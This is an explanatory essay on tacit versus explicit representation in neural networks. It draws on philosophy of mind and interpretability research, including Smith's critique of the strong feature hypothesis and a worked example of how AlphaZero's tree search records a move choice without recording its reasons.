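# Tacit computation in neural networks: behaviour produced without an internal representation of its reasons

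## Explicit and tacit representation in neural networks

A computation is tacit when nothing inside the system represents the rule it follows, the objective it serves or the reasons for its result. In an often-cited example from the late 1970s, the philosopher Daniel Dennett reported a programmer's remark that a chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark fitted the way the program played, but nothing in the program represented getting the queen out or doing so early.

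In *On Being Inexplicit*, Chandler (2000) relays the philosopher Robert Cummins's explanation of how this can happen. Suppose the program prefers to move its less valuable pieces first, and also prefers aggressive moves. The less valuable pieces have few aggressive moves early in a game, so the two preferences together tend to bring out the valuable pieces, including the queen, early. The code contains these two preferences but no rule about bringing the queen out early.

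A patient reader of a hand-written program's code can find out whether it explicitly represents the reasons for its behaviour. A neural network has no such code to read. Its designers specify how it learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out, from the numbers inside a trained network, what mechanism produces its behaviour. Much of that work has been a search for internal states that represent things. If networks also do things without representing the reasons, as the chess program did when it brought out its queen, some of those searches are for states that do not exist.

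### What there is to look at

A neural network turns an input, such as a chess position or a piece of text, into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. For each input, it computes numbers called activations, using weights that were set during training and stay the same for all inputs. These steps are arranged in layers. A typical layer multiplies the list of activations it receives by its weights, adds constants and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. In symbols, $h' = f(Wh + b)$, where $h$ is the list coming in, $h'$ is the list going out, and $W$ and $b$ are the weights. One run of the network from input to output is called a forward pass, and a language model normally makes one for each word or word fragment it adds to its text.

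The weights are the same whether White is winning or losing, so anything the network records about this position must be in the activations.

A layer with 1,000 activations maps each input to a point $h$ in a 1,000-dimensional space. Interpretability researchers usually assume that a feature, a property the network represents, corresponds to a direction $v$ in that space. The dot product $v \cdot h$ measures how strongly the feature is present. If it is large for Arabic text and small for everything else, and if later layers respond to it, the network has a direction for Arabic. A network can also represent more features than the space has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. This works if the features' directions overlap only slightly and only a few features are active at once.

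The word "feature" is ambiguous, because people use it both for the thing in the world and for the thing in the network. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* traces both uses through the founding papers of the field, sometimes within a single paper, and suggests borrowing the distinction between content and vehicle from the philosophy of mind. The content of a representation is what it is about, such as dog heads, and its vehicle is whatever inside the system carries that content, such as a direction. This separates what a network represents from where and how it represents it. Tacit representation fits the distinction awkwardly because it has content but no separate vehicle.

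Four tools come up again and again in the experiments.

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict some property from a network's activations. The simplest probe consists of one direction and a threshold. Barez and colleagues recount that between 2016 and 2019, researchers used probes to find many kinds of information in activations, from syntactic categories to sentence length. Finding information in the activations does not show that the network uses it.

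Activation patching tests whether a network uses the information in particular activations. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies the chosen activations from the first run into the second, and checks whether the second run's output changes. If it does, the output depends on something those activations carried.

A sparse autoencoder is a model trained to approximate each list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, $h \approx \sum_i a_i d_i$, where most $a_i$ are zero. Researchers usually name each direction $d_i$ by looking at the inputs on which it is most active. By mid-2024 the method worked on models with billions of weights.

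An attribution graph shows, for one input, which features caused other features and which caused the output. To draw it, researchers replace parts of the network with a dictionary of features that approximates them. Whatever the dictionary misses appears in the graph as unexplained error.

All of these methods except patching start from something the researcher can name or hopes to name. Patching still requires the researcher to choose where in the network to intervene.

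### Dennett's three kinds of representation

Dennett was arguing against the slogan "No computation without representation", which comes from a 1975 book by Jerry Fodor. Fodor held that thinking is computation over sentences in an inner language. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, his main argument was that the best available models of perception, concept learning and decision-making all treated mental processes as computations over representations. If those models were even roughly right, the mind had to have some medium for these representations.

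In his 1982 essay *Styles of Mental Representation*, Dennett replied that writing things down is only one way for a system to have information. He called a representation explicit when a physical object is in the right place in the system, the object has a meaning, and the system has a mechanism for reading it. Spitzer (2016), in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence*, gives the word "cat" as the clearest example of an explicit representation. A system implicitly represents whatever follows logically from what it represents explicitly. If it stores "Eeyore is a donkey" and "all donkeys have ears", it implicitly represents that Eeyore has ears, even if it has never drawn that conclusion.

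Dennett's example of tacit representation is a pocket calculator. When it computes 2 + 2, it explicitly represents the question, the answer and some interim results, but not the rules of arithmetic. Engineers designed its circuits to produce results that conform to those rules, so the calculator "knows" arithmetic only in the sense that it can calculate correctly.

Spitzer adds that a calculator could also work by looking sums up in a stored table. The entries would be explicit representations, because the calculator would fetch and use them. Both kinds of calculator would give the same answers for sums in the table. So whether a system such as a neural network represents something explicitly or tacitly depends on how it does the task, not on what the task is or whether the system succeeds at it.

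Dennett conceded that he had given "tacit" only "an impressionistic, ostensive definition", meaning that he had pointed at examples. The definition may be too broad, since the planets conform to Kepler's laws but nobody wants to say that they represent them. Chandler answers that the motion of the planets has no function, whereas a calculator's function is to do sums, which it would fail to do if arithmetic were different. Spitzer reaches a similar conclusion from the philosopher Fred Dretske's account, on which a representation must carry information and have the function of carrying it. Things can acquire such functions by learning as well as by design or natural selection, so a trained network can qualify.

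Fodor's own reply was tougher. He granted that people describe systems in this way, but denied that the descriptions explain anything unless an internal state with the right content is among the causes of the behaviour. He compared the case with water. People once used the word for all sorts of impure liquids, and H2O turned out to be what quenched thirst in all of them. Similarly, he thought that talk of beliefs and desires works because real internal states help cause the behaviour.

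This seems to go too far, since an opponent can use the remark "it wants its queen out early" to predict the chess program's play. But the prediction works because of the two preferences and the way pieces move, and someone who knew only the remark would not know why it works. Fodor is right at least that anyone who says a network tacitly follows a rule must still explain what produces the behaviour.

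What counts as explicit is also open to dispute. Dennett counts a formula as explicit if the system has a way to read it. According to Chandler, the cognitive scientist David Kirsh set a stricter condition, under which information is explicit only if the system can access it in a fixed, short time, however much else it has stored. Interpretability researchers face the same problem when a simple probe fails to find a property and a more powerful one succeeds. The second probe may have read something that was already there or done the computation itself.

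### The strong feature hypothesis

Lewis Smith brought this argument into interpretability in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). He was then working on sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind, but he offered the essay as his own view, not his team's. He complained that much of the field's practice relied on a claim that hardly anyone stated in full.

The first part of the claim is the linear representation hypothesis, that networks represent features as directions. Smith distinguishes a weak version, that networks represent some or many of the features they use this way, from a strong version, that they represent all or the vast majority this way. He thinks considerable evidence supports the weak version. But each new direction found adds little support for the strong version, because a method built to find directions will find them whether or not the network also works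 in other ways.

The second part, which he calls the monosemanticity assumption, is that each direction has a single meaning that a person can understand in isolation. Together the two parts make up the strong feature hypothesis. If it holds, a large enough catalogue of features completely describes the network, and one could hope to establish that a model is safe by going through the catalogue.

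A direction can have a definite role in a network's computation without corresponding to anything in the input or output. Smith asks the reader to imagine one that works like a loop counter in a program, tracking how many times some internal procedure has run. A researcher who looked at the texts on which it was active would therefore be unlikely to guess what it was.

Smith also doubts that there is a fixed stock of simple meanings to find. "Dog" might be one concept or a compound of the breeds. If a network represents coloured shapes by combining three colours with three shapes, it needs only six directions. A sparse autoencoder with spare capacity may instead learn nine, one for each combination, which makes its dictionary longer and in one respect worse. In the limit, a dictionary could have an entry for every example in the data, a point Smith credits to the OpenAI researcher Leo Gao.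 Smith found a milder case in his own work on small language models. In the sentences he was studying, some features clearly tracked whether a noun was singular or plural, but the texts that activated them most across the whole dataset suggested a narrower role. Following Wittgenstein, Smith takes a feature's meaning to be its use in the network, which need not be the same everywhere.

Dennett's work is relevant to what is still missing from the catalogues of features. Language models can state many facts for which researchers have found no feature, and people have inferred that there must be orders of magnitude more features to find. Smith observes that this inference assumes a network can hold a fact only by giving it a direction. A chess network, for example, might have a state that represents the rule for how a knight moves and that later steps use. It might equally have circuits and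 heuristics that together produce legal knight moves, with no state that represents the rule. A network cannot rely on explicit rules alone, because something has to apply them.

Smith suggests from this that circuits may be the primary objects, and that features are sometimes a residue they leave behind. Features are usually treated as primary, with circuits connecting them. His example is a feature for Arabic. Knowing that a network has this feature tells us something about how it holds the result of recognising Arabic, but not how it recognises it. The feature might respond only to letters of the Arabic alphabet, or it might also depend on grammar, which would require a very different mechanism that is much harder to explain.

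On a fair reading, the essay shows that the strong hypothesis is an extra assumption and that the successes of feature-finding support it less than they seem to. It does not prove that any particular network computes tacitly. Smith did not conclude that researchers should stop looking for features. A search that aims only to find examples of worrying behaviour can do well with explicit representations alone, but guarantees about the whole system need the strong hypothesis.

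In his later review of the essay, Smith wrote that he should have been more confident, and that a title saying the hypothesis "is wrong" would have been better. He had come to think that a version of the regress was a fatal objection. If a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, how does the feature understand the concept? He aimed this at versions of the hypothesis that include monosemanticity. He found it more defensible to claim only that directions are the main internal format, whatever they may mean, though he remained sceptical of this too. He also judged that the field had moved his way, and that people now valued sparse autoencoders more as tools for exploring a network than as a route to its true variables. This account of the field is one participant's impression, and he said his essay had probably done little to cause the change.

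If researchers fail to explain some part of a network in terms of features, the strong linear hypothesis may be false, or it may be true and the features may be ones that no human can understand. One reader who commented on the essay thought that existing techniques could not distinguish these cases, and another asked whether any experiment could, even in principle. Smith answered that a structure which clearly does a job in the algorithm but does not fit the feature model would count against the hypothesis, and he cited published work showing that one-dimensional features do not account for everything. He admitted that a defender could then loosen the definition of a feature. He also said that if there were a true set of features, a wide enough sparse autoencoder should converge on it, and that as far as he knew nobody had seen this happen, even in toy models. That is some evidence against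 the strong version, but a weak training method would produce the same failure.

The exchange leaves open what a single case of tacit computation would look like internally. Smith's example is a choice between two chess moves by AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which relies heavily on searching through possible continuations. He allows that some variable presumably corresponds to the choice of move A over move B. This would be a decision variable, an internal state that records which option the system chose and through which the choice reaches the output. The system need not also have a reason variable, a state that stands for a consideration in favour of A and through which that consideration changes the decision. Each of the following cases therefore requires establishing what the system records and what it does without recording it. Each also raises the question of how anyone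 could tell, since the calculator with the table and the calculator without it give the same answers.

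## Why some knowledge must be tacit, and what kinds there are

Written instructions have no effect until something follows them, and the ability to follow instructions cannot come entirely from more instructions. This is the main reason to think every system that uses rules must follow some of them tacitly.

### The regress argument

Lewis Carroll gave the argument its best-known form in 1895, in a short dialogue between Achilles and a tortoise. The tortoise accepts premise A, that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and premise B, that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. Achilles wants it to accept the conclusion Z, that the two sides are equal to each other, but the tortoise does not yet see why it must. So Achilles asks it to grant C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The tortoise grants C and then asks why it must accept Z given A,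 B and C. Achilles needs a premise D to cover that step, then another to cover the step from A, B, C and D, and so on, and the tortoise never gets to Z. It has all the statements it needs from the start, but it never performs the act of drawing the conclusion.

In the 1940s the philosopher Gilbert Ryle used this to argue against the view that a person who acts intelligently first considers some truth about how to act and then applies it. On this view, a good chess player recalls a maxim and then moves accordingly. But the player can also consider maxims well or badly, because he or she has to pick a relevant one and see that it fits the position. If doing that intelligently meant first considering another maxim, the player would never move. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle*, Ryle expressed this by saying that knowing how is logically prior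 to knowing that.

Dennett credited Ryle with the point and restated it for representations. Step by step, it goes like this:

1. Suppose a system uses a rule $R_0$ by consulting a representation of it.
2. To do so it must find the representation, read it and act on it. Call the rule for doing that $R_1$.
3. If using a rule always requires consulting a representation of it, the system must also consult a representation of $R_1$, which takes a rule $R_2$, and so on without end.
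4. A system that acts in finite time cannot complete an endless series of consultations. So there is some rule $R_n$ that it follows without consulting any representation of it.

Fodor admitted that it was hard to find an area of cognitive psychology to which Ryle's arguments would not apply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Gilbert Ryle*. He answered Ryle with the example of a computer. A computer can look up a rule in its memory using operations that its makers built into it, so the series of consultations stops almost at once. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that inner rules are impossible. In giving it, Fodor also concedes step 4, because the machine carries out its built-in operations without consulting a description of them.

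The argument does not determine $n$. A general-purpose computer needs only a small set of built-in operations and can store everything else as data, including its chess tactics, its goals and its assessment of the opponent. A pocket calculator made only of circuits stores no rules. Both satisfy step 4. So the regress shows only that the idea of a network with an unrepresented goal, or an unrepresented rule for moving a knight, is coherent, and gives no reason to think that any particular network is like this.

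For the same reason, the regress seems less damaging to the strong feature hypothesis than Smith came to believe. He asks how a feature could itself understand a concept, which is a fair question for someone who thinks understanding is just having the feature. But the hypothesis describes a network as operations on features, and a defender can agree that nothing represents the operations. The dispute is then about how much the operations do, and settling it requires looking at networks.

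### Cummins's three kinds of inexplicit information

*Inexplicit Information* (Cummins, 1986) proposes three places where a system could have information that it does not represent, using Dennett's chess program as a running example.

He first ruled out a case that only appears to involve a tacit goal. Suppose a chess program contains the rule "whenever circumstance C obtains, construct the goal of deploying the currently highest rated piece". If C tends to obtain early in the game, while the queen is still on the board, the program will construct the goal of deploying the queen. The code contains no reference to queens, but the running system has an ordinary explicit goal. Similarly, finding no representation of a goal in a neural network's weights doesn't show that the network never represents it, because the network may construct a representation in its activations when the relevant circumstances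 arise.

In the first case that interested him, the order of events carries the information. A program that looks for faults in electrical circuits might check the capacitors only after verifying the power supply. When it reaches the instruction to check the capacitors, it has the information that the power supply is fine, since it could not have got there otherwise. It doesn't need to store that fact in memory. Cummins called such information control-implicit, and programmers rely on it constantly. His explanation of the early queen by two preferences relies partly on it too. Once the program turns to queen moves, it is in effect assuming that no lesser piece has an aggressive enough move, and early in a game it makes that assumption much too soon.

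Neural networks have something similar, because their layers always run in the same order. Suppose the early layers of a language model join fragments of words into whole words. Training can then fit a later layer to whole words without any activation that represents "the joining is finished". Some large models also contain a switch that sends each fragment of text to one of several blocks of weights, known as experts. If an expert receives only computer code, its weights can suit code even if nothing inside it represents the fact that its input is code.

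Information can also lie partly outside the system. Cummins's example is a set of directions to his house: "Two lefts, a right, opposite the blue Chevy station wagon." A person can reach the house by following them but can't deduce from them where it is. Someone who also had directions to Paul's house couldn't tell whether Cummins and Paul live in the same place without following both sets on the ground or on a detailed map. The missing information is in the layout of the streets and the neighbours' habits, so the directions may lead to the wrong place if the Chevy's owner goes out for the evening.

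Cummins called this domain-implicit information. A chess program might have it if its tactics for controlling the centre were poor in a way that good opponents could exploit. These opponents would all respond in much the same way, until only the queen could protect the program's knights. Bringing the queen out early would then be the opponents' goal, though it would still be a flaw in the program.

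An image classifier mentioned in Budding's *What Do Large Language Models Know* (2025) is a good neural counterpart, although Budding uses it to show that networks can learn spurious correlations. Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues found in 2019 that the classifier recognised horses by a watermark that appeared on all the horse pictures in its training data. The test pictures came from the same dataset, so the test did not expose the problem. Someone who searched this network for its knowledge of what horses look like would find, at best, a watermark detector. The connection between watermarks and horses lay in the collection of photographs, so the classifier might have done badly on other photographs, just as the directions fail when the Chevy is gone.

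Lastly, a system can have information by executing a rule. Cummins imagined a program called FIXIT that diagnoses faulty appliances. A novice who knows that an unplugged appliance will not start can infer that the plug is worth checking. An expert skips the inference and checks the plug whenever an appliance will not start. A program could store the expert's rule in memory and look it up, or it could have the rule as an instruction and just check the plug. Cummins noted that the difference matters if we want the system to alter its own rules, because it can only alter rules that it represents.

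The chess program might contain the instruction "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen". The program represents the positions of the pieces and the fact that it is early. It can use these representations as premises and, if it is a program that learns, check them against evidence, but it cannot do either with the instruction. Cummins compares the program to a rubber band, which "executes" the rule of stretching when pulled. He therefore denies that the program believes it should get its queen out early, although whoever wrote the instruction presumably did believe this.

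In a network, such an instruction could be a single weight. Let $e$ be an activation that is high early in the game, and let the network compute its score for a queen move as

$$s = w\,e + (\text{contributions from other activations}),$$

with $w$ positive. Here $e$ represents the stage of the game if later steps use it that way. The weight $w$ makes the network favour queen moves early on, but no later layer receives $w$. Later layers receive at most $s$, in which the contribution from $e$ has already merged with all the others.

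The computer stores $w$ as a number in memory and reads it, but it does not follow that the network represents anything by $w$. Cummins made a similar point about chess programs, which can be stored in a file on disk. The file contains representations for the interpreter, the separate program that reads the instructions and carries them out, but none for the chess program. In the same way, the weights are data for the software that runs the network.

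Cummins thought that all three kinds of information were essential to explaining what systems do, and that cognitive science had neglected them because it was fixated on stored knowledge. But he would not call any of it knowledge or belief, even tacit. The comparison with rubber bands suggests why one might hesitate. If executing a rule only meant behaving in accordance with it, any system would execute every rule that happened to fit its behaviour.

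### Between conforming to a rule and representing it

Many rules fit any given behaviour. Budding imagines a network that correctly sorts pictures of cats and dogs. Its behaviour fits the rule that pointy ears mean cat and floppy ears mean dog, but if the cats in the pictures also have slitted pupils and the dogs have round ones, it fits a rule about pupils equally well. In 1970 the philosopher W. V. Quine raised this difficulty against Noam Chomsky, who had explained people's speech by grammatical rules they know but cannot state. If several sets of rules describe the speech equally well, and the speaker represents none of them, it is unclear what would make it true that one set guides the speaker and the others do not.

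The philosopher Gareth Evans answered with a small language. It has ten names, *a* to *j*, and ten predicates, *F* to *O*. Each sentence consists of one predicate and one name, so there are 100 sentences. The name *a* refers to John and *b* to Harry, while *F* means "is bald" and *G* means "is happy", so *Fa* means that John is bald and *Gb* means that Harry is happy.

Two speakers could both understand all 100 sentences but have different dispositions. One learned each sentence separately, like phrases from a phrasebook, and has 100 dispositions, one for each sentence. The other has 20, one for each word, and two of them combine whenever the speaker hears a sentence. Both speakers would give the same answers to any question about what the 100 sentences mean. Neither needs an inner statement that *a* refers to John.

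We can tell the two speakers apart by how damage affects them and how they learn. If the second speaker loses the disposition for *a*, they stop understanding all ten sentences about John at once. If they also lose the disposition for *F*, they stop understanding the nine remaining sentences that contain *F*. The first speaker can lose *Fa* and still understand *Ga*. Now suppose that, with no damage, each speaker learns that a new sentence, *Fk*, means that Susan is bald. The first speaker learns only that sentence. The second already understands *F*, so can work out that *k* refers to Susan and then understand the other nine sentences that contain *k*.

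So the 20 rules describe something real about the second speaker that is absent from the first, even though neither speaker represents the rules. On this view, as Wright (1986) summarises it in *Theory of Meaning a Philosophical Project*, tacit knowledge consists in dispositions to form beliefs about what sentences mean. The right set of rules then depends on the causal structure of the physical states, presumably in the brain, that make up those dispositions. The evidence from damage is fallible, because the first speaker's ten dispositions for sentences about John might happen to lie close together in the brain, and one injury could destroy them all.

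Martin Davies, also a philosopher, developed this idea in the late 1980s and applied it to neural networks in 1990. He wanted a notion stronger than conforming to a rule and weaker than representing it. Budding sets out Davies's three conditions and illustrates them with a toy network that completes prompts about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin".

- Semantic description: the network's inputs and outputs must mean something. "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to" both concern the tower's location, so the inputs fall into patterns according to their meaning.
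- Causal systematicity: where several inputs and outputs share such a pattern, a common mechanism inside the network must produce all of them. One mechanism should take the network from all the Eiffel Tower prompts to "Paris", and a different one should deal with the Brandenburg Gate.
- Syntactic structure: inputs that share a meaning must also share some physical property that causes the network to process them by the common mechanism. "Syntactic" has nothing to do with grammar here.

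A network that had memorised every prompt separately would fail the second condition, as the phrasebook speaker does. The condition answers Quine, because one can interfere with the mechanism and see which outputs change. The middle notion also answers Fodor's complaint that talk of tacit rules explains nothing without an inner cause, because its definition includes an inner cause, although that cause need not represent the rule.

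Dennett counts the early queen as tacit representation, but Davies would probably classify it as mere conformity. In the version with two preferences, the preferences help to produce every early queen move. They also help to produce the program's other moves, so removing them would change its play from start to finish. That makes them a poor candidate for a mechanism specific to bringing out the queen. In the version where opponents draw the queen out, the pattern also depends on the opponents' play, and the program may have no such mechanism. It is therefore worth asking which of the two notions is involved in any claim that a network "tacitly knows" something.

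### Whether language models meet Davies's conditions

Davies denied that the neural networks of his day had tacit knowledge, at least those with distributed representations, in which each item is a pattern over many units and each unit takes part in many patterns. The patterns vary with context, so a network might represent "coffee" by slightly different patterns in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". The inputs about coffee then have no physical property in common, and nothing guarantees that a common mechanism handles them. Such a network would fail the condition of syntactic structure and, as a result, the condition of causal systematicity.

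This puts distributed networks in the same class as look-up tables, which seems wrong for a network that handles new sentences well. Still, many connectionists would have accepted the denial. *Connectionism, competence, and explanation* (1990) describes a standard view, due to Paul Smolensky, on which a theory stated in rules describes an idealised part of a network's behaviour. On this view, the network's knowledge of the rules, explicit or tacit, plays no part in explaining that behaviour. The paper contrasts this with what it calls a rogue model, in which one system, or one aspect of a system, embodies the rules and another does not.

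Budding replies that Davies asked for too much. Instead of a shared property, she requires only that the network map inputs with similar meanings to nearby points in the space of its activations. Language models do this through their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that stand for words and are similar for words with similar meanings. The network tends to process nearby points in similar ways, which may give it causal systematicity even though no two inputs have exactly the same pattern.

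The strict condition may be easier to meet for single words than either of them suggests. A language model typically begins by looking up each word or fragment in a table, so "coffee" starts with the same list of numbers in both phrases, and context changes those numbers only in later layers. Paraphrases are harder, since two descriptions of the Eiffel Tower may have no words in common. Here Budding does need proximity, but a network can still treat two nearby points very differently, for instance when they lie on opposite sides of a threshold.

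The argument therefore depends on what happens inside actual models. Budding's evidence is a 2022 study by Kevin Meng and colleagues. They corrupted a language model's activations until it no longer completed a factual prompt correctly, then restored them piece by piece to see which ones brought back the answer. This pointed to certain middle layers, which seemed to work like a memory that takes in a subject and returns its properties. They then changed the weights of one such layer so that the model would place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Such edits mostly carried over to paraphrases of the prompt and mostly left unrelated facts alone. After another edit moved the tower to Berlin, the model gave walking directions there that passed the Brandenburg Gate.

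That is roughly what we would expect if the network used a common mechanism for all the prompts about the tower. Budding calls the evidence compelling but preliminary and gives reasons for caution. The edits sometimes failed to generalise or changed unrelated answers, and in 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues found that editing other places in the network worked about as well. Restoring activations in one place may therefore bring back a fact that is stored elsewhere, and the mechanism may extend over several layers.

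The better the evidence that researchers can find a fact in a network and rewrite it, the less tacit the fact looks. If a network stores an entry for the Eiffel Tower and reads it when the tower comes up, it resembles the calculator with a stored table of sums, which represents its entries explicitly. Budding anticipates this problem by distinguishing two senses of "tacit". Knowledge is tacit in her epistemic sense if an observer has to do a lot of interpretative work to find it. It is tacit in her metaphysical sense only if nobody could describe the structures behind the behaviour in terms of meaning, even in principle. The facts that Meng and colleagues edited are tacit at most in the epistemic sense. Davies's conditions can show that a rule corresponds to a real mechanism, but not whether the mechanism contains a representation of the rule.

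### Ramsey's objection

Perhaps "tacit representation" is a bad name. In *Representation Reconsidered*, Ramsey (2007) sets what he calls the job description challenge, which requires anyone who posits a representation to explain how some physical state serves as a representation in the system. They must say what the state does that only a representation would do, as well as what it is about.

Ramsey argues that the notion of tacit representation confuses representation with the dispositions of the underlying machinery, and that researchers should stop using it. Researchers say that a network's overall architecture encodes its know-how, even though particular parts usually don't correspond to particular things known. They say this largely because the architecture helps to cause the right outputs, but Ramsey points out that an engine's architecture does too.

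The objection to the word "representation" is hard to resist. If engineers explained how a calculator's circuits add, saying that the circuits also represent the laws of addition would add nothing to the explanation. Cummins partly agrees, since he speaks of information that a system has without representing it. We lose little by giving up the word, because a computation can be tacit without being a tacit representation of anything. But ascribing content still helps us decide which behaviour counts as a mistake. A calculator that answers 5 to 2 + 2 is wrong by the standard of arithmetic, and a description of its circuits alone doesn't include that standard.

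Ramsey's challenge is more awkward for explicit representation. He is equally sceptical of the receptor notion, on which a state represents something because it responds reliably to it and then influences other states. He thinks such states often do no more than a relay in an electrical circuit. Yet for many of the features that interpretability researchers report, the only evidence is this kind of reliable response and influence. A direction that is active for Arabic text and affects later layers may represent Arabic, or may only relay between certain letters and certain outputs.

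He mainly accepts a state as a representation when it belongs to a model that the system works on in place of the thing itself. A program's internal board would qualify if the program used it to work out the result of a move before playing it. By that standard, whether a state is explicit depends on how later steps use it, and a strong correlation between the state and the thing is only initial evidence.

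### Kirsh's account

David Kirsh's test for explicitness, unlike Dennett's, is about how much work it takes to get at the information. The number 1,000 is obviously divisible by 10 when written in decimal. This is not obvious when it is written in binary, as 1111101000, but anyone used to binary can see from the three final zeros that it is divisible by 8. Changing the notation changes only the amount of work needed to discover a given fact about the number.

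On this account explicitness comes in degrees and depends on what is doing the reading. That suits neural networks. Let two activations $a$ and $b$ each be either 0 or 1, and suppose what matters is whether they differ. No single direction with a threshold can separate the cases where they differ from the cases where they match. One more simple nonlinear step is enough, because

$$a + b - 2\max(0,\; a + b - 1)$$

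equals 1 when $a$ and $b$ differ and 0 when they match. Before that step the information is there but costs something to extract. Afterwards, a single activation carries it. When a simple probe fails and a slightly more powerful one succeeds, this may be all that has happened, and a dispute about whether the network "really" represented the difference would have little point.

Almost anything that a forward pass computes would meet Kirsh's demand for a fixed, short access time, because in most networks every layer takes a fixed time, whatever the network has learned. It seems more useful to count the steps needed to get from the activations to the information.

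Cummins pointed out that a system with the rule about checking the plug can act faster than one that has to infer it from a belief about unplugged appliances. A rule built in as an instruction needs no lookup. If explicitness were only speed of use, a rule that a system merely executes would be among its most explicit. Kirsh's idea therefore works best with Cummins's requirement that other processes can use the information too. A chess network's weight $w$ acts instantly on the network's own queen moves, but if the network cannot also use $w$ to predict that an identically trained opponent will bring its queen out early, it has the rule for only one purpose.

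## Tree search: a recorded choice with its reasons spread over the search

AlphaZero combines a neural network with an ordinary program that searches through possible continuations of a game. DeepMind's engineers wrote the search program, so its workings are known, and everything it stores while choosing a move can be inspected. This makes the search a convenient first test of Smith's distinction between a decision and its reasons.

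### How AlphaZero chooses a move

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the network as a function $(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$, where $s$ is a position and $\theta$ is the network's weights. The policy $\mathbf{p}$ is a list of probabilities, one for each move, used as a first guess at which moves are worth considering. The value $v$ is an estimate of how the game will end, from −1 for a loss through 0 for a draw to +1 for a win.

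The search program builds a tree with the current position at its root and a branch for each move it considers. For every branch it stores the network's probability for the move (the prior, $P$), the number of times it has tried the move (the visit count, $N$) and the average value of the positions it has reached through that move ($Q$). It then repeats a cycle called a simulation.

A simulation begins at the root and works down the tree. At each position $s$ the program takes the move $a$ with the highest selection score, which in the form AlphaZero took over from its predecessor AlphaGo Zero is

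$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1 + N(s,a)}.$$

Here $N(s)$ counts how often the search has reached the position, $N(s,a)$ counts how often it has tried move $a$ there, and $c$ is a constant. The first term favours moves that have turned out well so far. The second is a bonus for moves that the network rated highly but the search has not examined much. This bonus shrinks whenever the program tries the move and slowly grows while the program tries others.

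Selection eventually reaches a position that is not in the tree. The program adds it (called expansion) and runs the network on it once to get a value for the position and priors for the available moves. It then goes back up the path to the root, adding one to each visit count and including the new value in each average. The program reverses the sign of the value at alternate levels because what is good for one player is bad for the other. On the opponent's turns, selection therefore tends to choose replies that are bad for the player at the root.

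When the time is up, AlphaZero plays the root move with the most visits. The averages affect this choice only through the visits they steered during the search. In training, Silver and colleagues allowed 800 simulations per move and had the program choose at random in proportion to the visit counts. In matches, it had a minute per move and searched about 80,000 positions a second, or nearly five million positions per move.

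### A choice between A and B

Suppose a player has two legal moves, A and B, and the network gives them priors of 0.4 and 0.6. Let $c$ be 1, let the average for an untried move count as 0, and let $N(s)$ start at 1 because the network has already evaluated the root. Seven simulations might then go as follows, with all values given from the root player's side.

| Simulation | Selection score of A | Selection score of B | Move tried | Value found | New average for that move |
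|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | B | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.72 | B | −0.40 | −0.05 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.30 | A | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.35 | A | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.40 | A | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 6 | 0.47 | 0.44 | A | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 7 | 0.43 | 0.48 | B | −0.35 | −0.15 |

The network gives the position right after B a good score, 0.30. The second simulation goes one move further, to R, a strong reply by the opponent, and the score there is −0.40. The seventh goes through R to the root player's best answer, which barely improves the score. Every position reached through A scores between 0.20 and 0.25. A ends with four visits and an average of 0.22, and B with three visits and an average of −0.15, so AlphaZero plays A. It would have played B if it had stopped after two simulations.

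The choice of A is a decision variable, since the program returns it and then makes the move. The program also stores the counts and averages behind it. But none of these numbers alone is enough to tell what is wrong with B. Three dull positions worth −0.15 each would have given B the same average as one promising position and two bad ones.

### What counts as a reason

Smith granted that we can sometimes read a position's strength from AlphaZero's value network. But he wrote that if AlphaZero chose A because a search 200 moves deep gave A the better expected value, explicit reasons for the choice may not be represented anywhere "except at the level of the entire system".

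AlphaZero does record this reason, so it is an odd example of an unrecorded one. The averages 0.22 and −0.15 are its estimates of the expected result after A and after B, and they affect the decision by changing where the visits go. If "B tends to turn out worse" is a reason for playing A, the average for B is a reason variable. Smith's claim is more plausible if it is about why B tends to turn out worse.

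Even then, the tree may contain an answer. One way to find it is to start at B and follow the most visited reply at each step. In the example this gives B, then R, then the root player's best answer, with a value of −0.35 at the end. Most chess players would accept that as the reason for rejecting B. Reading lines out of the search is also common practice. Silver and colleagues printed the line AlphaZero rated best from each of twelve popular openings. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) mentions DecodeChess, a program that explains positions in terms of chess concepts and counts a concept as relevant only if an engine's search tree proves that it affects the course of the game.

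In Dennett's terms, the refutation of B looks implicit rather than tacit. The tree explicitly represents the moves and their values, and these imply that B fails because of R.

Someone inspecting the tree can conclude that R refutes B, but AlphaZero itself never does. Each simulation that passes through B reads the statistics for R and tends to go towards it, so R does help to lower B's average. But no step examines the whole line, and no later step receives the information that R refutes B. If a third move, C, failed to the same reply, the search would have to discover this again in the branch under C, unless the network's outputs already pointed to it. A human player who had understood what was wrong with B would probably look for R at once.

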